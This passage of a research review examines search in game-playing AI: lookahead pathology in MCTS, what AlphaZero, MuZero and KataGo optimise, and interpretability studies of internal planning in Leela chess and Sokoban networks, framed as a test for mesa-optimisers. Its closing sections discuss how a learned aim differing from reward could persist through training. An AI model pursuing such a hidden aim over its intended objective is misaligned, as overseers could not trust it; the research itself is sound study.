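A longer search can also make play worse for reasons other than wrong values. In the 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. Later work traced it mainly to games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and evaluations that can take only a few values. The effect is rare in real games, though researchers have found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the seed-sowing game Kalah.

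Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS can suffer from it too. They invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move gives it up with probability $\gamma$, which they call the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where every move keeps the win, to 1, where all of those other moves give it up.

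For a game with two moves per position, $\gamma = 1$ and an evaluator that knows the true winner of every position, the equations give the share of positions that are wins for the player to move, both after the right first move and after the wrong one.

| Moves ahead | Wins after the right move | Wins after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
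| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A search that spreads its visits evenly mostly evaluates positions at the deepest level it has reached, since there are far more of them. The average value of these positions is almost the same after either move, so the difference between the moves at shallower levels disappears in the overall mean. The search goes wrong even though the evaluator makes no mistakes, because it averages over lines that no competent player would follow.

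Their theorem says that UCT with $N$ nodes must behave this way at $\gamma = 1$ if its exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$. For 1,000 nodes that is about 8,500, whereas game programs use constants near 1. The theorem alone is therefore little cause for concern, but in simulations the effect appeared at much lower constants.

These experiments used games 50 moves deep, with 500 games for each setting and searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. This time the evaluations were imperfect, drawn at random from the scores Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. At $\gamma = 1$, longer searches chose worse moves under every setting tested. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this happened mainly with many moves per position and a high exploration constant, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the effect almost disappeared. The results don't contradict the convergence proof, because the searches rarely reached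 the end of a game.

Chess has positions of the dangerous kind. Using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled. They did not show that MCTS gets worse with more search in chess itself, and the search used in the artificial games, UCT, has no policy, unlike AlphaZero's. A good prior sends most visits down sensible lines instead of spreading them evenly. This pathology is therefore worth checking for in AlphaZero or KataGo, especially when the prior is flat, but it is unlikely to explain their known failures. It also can't explain the collapse of Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search, which did not average.

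Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the number of simulations before relying on MCTS in a new setting. The plot shows whether performance declines as simulations increase, whatever the cause.

### What a search of realistic length optimises

Gwern's claim about the limit holds only with the true rules and an enormous search budget. AlphaZero and KataGo have the rules, and near the end of a game or in a forced sequence they also have enough budget for the search to optimise the real result. Over the rest of the game, the search optimises a forecast of the result, as Turner says. Adding simulations extends the part of the game where the search can optimise the real result, but no feasible search comes close to doing so from the opening in Go.

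MuZero doesn't have the rules below the root of its search tree, so no amount of search would be enough to correct all of its network's errors. Its search converges on the best play in the learned model, even where the model is wrong about consequences or rewards. In Atari, with a discount of 0.997 per step, the value at the end of a line still counts for half its size after 231 steps. A search deep enough to make that value negligible would depend entirely on rewards predicted hundreds of steps further ahead than the model was trained to predict. Real rewards affect MuZero only between searches, through training and through the new screen it sees after each action.

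The comparison with a cache also fails here. A cache returns only what the function computed earlier for the same input, whereas the network also produces outputs for inputs that no search has examined, and Grupen and colleagues found its worst errors there. Until these outputs are checked, they can change what the function computes. Gwern would reply that search and training do check them. They do so reliably for positions that come up often, but self-play rarely tests the moves that the network underrates.

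AlphaGo Zero's early games give some support to both Turner and Gwern. After three hours of training, the program greedily tried to capture stones, although it already searched with the true rules and was rewarded only for winning. It stopped doing this as further training changed the network, while the search and the reward stayed the same. Turner can point out that the evaluator determined how the program played at any given time, and Gwern can point out that the reward eventually corrected the evaluator.

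KataGo's results show a similar pattern. Search protects it far better against the passing and gift attacks, which play out within a few moves, than against the cyclic attack, which takes about a hundred. Search corrects an error when it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequences. The further away they are, the more the choice of move depends on the network.

If Gwern is right, increasing simulations with the network held fixed should improve results and move the value at the root closer to the actual results. MuZero's and AlphaZero's steady gains in Go fit the first prediction. If the value at the root rises while results get worse, the search is exploiting overestimates, which supports Turner. A tester should record both the value and the results, because the value alone would look like progress in either case.

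A more direct test would separate the reward from the evaluator. Gwern expects AlphaZero to play to lose if losing earns more, and Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when the two conflict, which they never do in ordinary games. A tester could create that conflict by swapping the scores for winning and losing in the part of the search that scores finished games, while leaving the network unchanged. The search would then use the new rewards for finished games and the network's old forecasts for all other positions. In Connect Four, where a solver could supply the correct moves for the swapped game, the tester could record how many moves before the end the program starts playing for the new reward, and how much earlier it starts with each tenfold increase in simulations.

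## Whether the network has a search or an aim of its own

People wrote the tree search in AlphaZero, MuZero and KataGo, so it is not a mesa-optimiser, however inaccurate the learned values it uses are. But the network that it calls might itself compare continuations within a single pass and rank them by something other than the chance of winning. Researchers can't settle this from games alone, so they have begun to examine the calculation inside such networks, mostly in chess and Sokoban.

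### Look-ahead, search and an objective

A network looks ahead if it represents a later move and that representation affects its choice now. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. A network that follows one forced line to checkmate therefore looks ahead but doesn't search. An objective is the quantity that a search uses to rank its plans.

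| Claim about the network | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|
| It looks ahead | Altering its representation of a later move changes the move it chooses now |
| It searches | It represents rival plans, and altering its evaluation of one changes which plan it follows |
| It has an objective | One quantity explains how it ranks plans, even in unfamiliar positions |

For some networks, there may be no clear answer to whether the last claim is true. A critic of the mesa-optimiser idea suggested that trained systems might be broadly capable without dividing neatly into a goal and a means of pursuing it. Such a system could plan well in new situations without maximising any one obvious quantity.

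### Byrnes's doubts and Hubinger's suspicion

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suspects that the network in programs like AlphaGo contains no search of this kind, though he says he can't prove it. There is no apparent reason for training to produce a second planner when the programmers have already supplied one. Byrnes also doubts that a residual network, the type these programs used, could manage such a complicated task. One pass through it has a fixed number of layers, so it can't search for longer in a difficult position.

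Another commenter replied that internal search would be more useful to a value network trained to predict the results of games played with search. Byrnes accepted this point. It applies to AlphaZero's value output, and a similar point applies to its policy. The training loss measures how well the network predicts the external search, not how much an internal search would add to it, so looking a few moves ahead could reduce the loss.

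Evan Hubinger suspects that AlphaZero's policy network does some search, and thinks it would have to do more to match the full program on its own. The critic mentioned above disagreed, arguing that rules of thumb could reach any level of play on realistic tasks, and that a larger network might stop doing anything like a tree search. An invented game shows that rules of thumb can't be enough for every task. On each turn, a player adds A or B to a string, and a standard scrambling function replaces the whole string. After ten turns, the string's first binary digit decides the winner. The scrambling seems to leave no pattern to learn, so a player has to work through the 1,024 possible sequences. Chess has many useful patterns, so this example doesn't show what a chess network learns.

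### Chess concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They trained probes, simple linear formulas that predict a concept such as king safety from the activations, and compared each with a probe given only the network's input. If the probe on the activations predicts better, the network has computed something relevant to the concept.

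Many concepts passed this test, although the network had never seen a human game. McGrath and colleagues repeated the measurements at every block of layers and at many stages of training. Many concepts emerged at about the same early point, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly, and a second training run developed in much the same way. When the team predicted the network's value output from sets of concepts, material explained most of it early in training, while king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only later.

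Probes show correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so a network may contain information that it doesn't use. In their Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to read which way the player would move and another to read which way boxes would move. The first scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy and the second 86. Altering what the first probe read changed the player's move as intended in only 7% of cases, while altering what the second read did so in 49%.

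A concept can affect play without being an aim. A program that plays only to win should take king safety into account, because an exposed king often leads to a loss. King safety would be a separate aim only if the program pursued it even when doing so reduced its chance of winning.

Probes also find only the concepts that someone thinks to test for. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used a similar approach on an AlphaZero program for 9×9 Hex, testing for ideas that people teach to beginners. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero's chess network without starting from a human list. It selected those that another program could learn and that differed from human play, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters through puzzles. If the network represents ideas that people have no name for, a list of familiar concepts could also miss an unfamiliar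 aim.

### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information and observing the output. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) applies this test to a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, run without tree search. The network learned to match the search results from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search, much as AlphaZero's network does. It is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so it may store information about a move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

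They began with 900,000 puzzles that each had one winning move. To exclude puzzles solvable with simple patterns, they discarded any in which a much smaller network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. Of the rest, they kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. Each side's turn counts as one move here, so the third move is the player's second.

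For each puzzle, they made a slightly different position, for example by adding a pawn. The change had to make Leela reject the original move while hardly affecting the small network. They ran Leela on both positions, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this lowers the probability $p$ of the correct move, the network was using information stored on that square. They measured the effect as the fall in

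$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is called the log odds.

At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those on the most influential of 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. The 61 squares exclude the first move's landing square and the one where the position had changed. The network's choice of first move therefore depended heavily on information about where a piece would land two moves later.

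Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information travels. A transformer's attention heads move information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often carried it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. They cut this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Removing all 4,095 other connections in the same head had much less effect.

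Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. It gives each square $y$ the score

$$h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c$$

where $h_y$ is the activations on that square, $h_{t_1}$ is the activations on the first move's landing square, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time. On a copy of the network with random weights it was right only 15% of the time, so the probe was not working out the chess by itself.

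The experiments provide strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in selected positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The small network is also an imperfect stand-in for pattern recognition, since a larger one may have learned patterns that the small one couldn't. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test for search.

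Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two different first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network were comparing the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe predicted the seventh only weakly.

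The same attention head could carry information back from the third or the fifth move when the landing squares formed a similar pattern. This reuse at different distances resembles a general method more than a store of memorised answers. But the mechanism depended strongly on the pattern of captures and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

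Byrnes argues that there is no reason for training to produce a second planner. The Leela results count against this, because Leela's network learned to look ahead while being trained to predict an external search. The results do not show that the network runs anything as thorough as that search.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

The same Leela network sometimes finds the right move internally and then plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

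The network still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. Replacing activations on the third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and probes identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. However, 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check, instead of the right one.

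Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play. They measured how the moves preferred at each layer would change features such as king safety and the opponent's threats, and found that late layers increasingly favoured safer moves. They then shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the output gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, using a direction worked out from ordinary positions rather than from the puzzles. The shift recovered 71.7% of the discarded solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had solved before.

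This caution does not match the training target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the 8,648 puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of the visits on average. The positions had probably never occurred in training, so the network seems to be applying a caution that works in ordinary games.

### Planning in networks with no external search

Sokoban networks give clearer evidence of internal planning, but such planning was also more useful to them. The ones in these studies were trained by reinforcement learning, without a tree search or a supplied model of the game. They are recurrent, so they keep a memory from one move to the next and can continue working on a plan, whereas AlphaZero's network starts afresh in every position.

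*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. For each square, the researchers used probes to read which way the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Together these readings formed routes, which appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes started on an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate, although nothing on the board had changed.

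They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. The network normally took the short route. Altering its activations at the last layer made it complete the level by the long route in 98.8% of the player levels and 80.6% of the box levels. Altering them in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a residual network that played Sokoban, which weakens Byrnes's doubt that such a network could plan.

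It was less clear whether the planning amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could read box movements from the network about 50 steps ahead, but found no representation of several plans at once and no value for each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, traced the mechanism through the network's weights and found rival plans after all. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. In 59 of them, a high number marks a planned movement through that square.

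1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend each piece by one square at a time, either straight ahead or round a corner.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can develop.
4. Where two paths conflict, each weakens the other, and the stronger one survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked the third step by making the negative numbers at a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. They found similar mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

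They call the network a mesa-optimiser because it generates rival paths and selects between them by a learned quantity, the strength of each path's activations. This fits their earlier definition of search if activation strength counts as a value. The classification is reasonable, but activation strength also depends on a path's shape and on how recently the network extended it, so the objective is not cleanly separate from the planning method.

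### What would count as an aim other than winning

In Sokoban, the quantity the network learned, path strength, differs from the reward. The reward is -0.1 for each step, 1 for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, so a planner that maximised it would choose shorter routes. Path strength does not measure length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path tends to connect a box to its target first.

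To test whether the network prefers the shorter path or the one that connects sooner, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished paths in its memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each needed two more squares to connect. The network chose the longer path, whose activations were stronger when it connected. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter path. The reward favors the shorter path in both cases, so the first choice departs from it, but harmlessly, since six extra pushes lose only 0.6 points. This mismatch resembles that of the maze program that follows arrows instead of seeking exits.

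Leela's caution is a less convincing example, because the policy may have misjudged the sacrifice. In 97% of the discarded puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy chose. This could suggest that something other than winning guided the choice, but the policy had no access to those ratings when it chose. They come from separate passes through the network, each on a position one move later.

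The point at which the network discards the solution also suggests a habit. In 63% of these puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last stage at which squares exchange information, and lost that rank only in the final calculation, which treats each square separately. That calculation can reweight what earlier layers found, but it can't explore new consequences across the board. A network that looked several moves ahead for safer positions and accepted a worse result to reach them would be evidence of an aim. Sandmann and colleagues traced the moves of the winning line but not those of the safer alternative, so their experiment did not test for this.

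Both Cruz and Jenner's team were even less likely to find a different aim, because they mostly studied positions in which Leela played well. None of the Leela or Sokoban studies examined the networks of AlphaZero, MuZero or KataGo. The Sokoban network comes closest here to an internal planner with its own objective, but it learned to plan under different conditions from those in which AlphaZero was trained. Wrong forecasts explain KataGo's known failures better than wrong aims do.

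Training the network to match the search policy should encourage look-ahead that helps it predict the search, and should suppress an aim that leads to different moves. In the earlier three-move example, the search gave A, B and C 5.4%, 3.3% and 91.4% of the visits. Suppose an internal aim made the network favour A, and its policy gave the three moves 50%, 3% and 47%. The policy loss would be 0.84 instead of the minimum of 0.35, and gradient descent would reduce whatever caused the difference.

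The strength of this correction depends on how often such positions occur. If they make up one training position in 10,000, the aim adds about 0.00005 to the average loss. If the aim and winning always favour the same moves in training, the aim adds nothing to the loss.

An aim that also affected the value output would be harder to remove, because the search would choose moves that served the aim and the policy would then learn to copy them. Only training on the results of finished games would counteract the aim.
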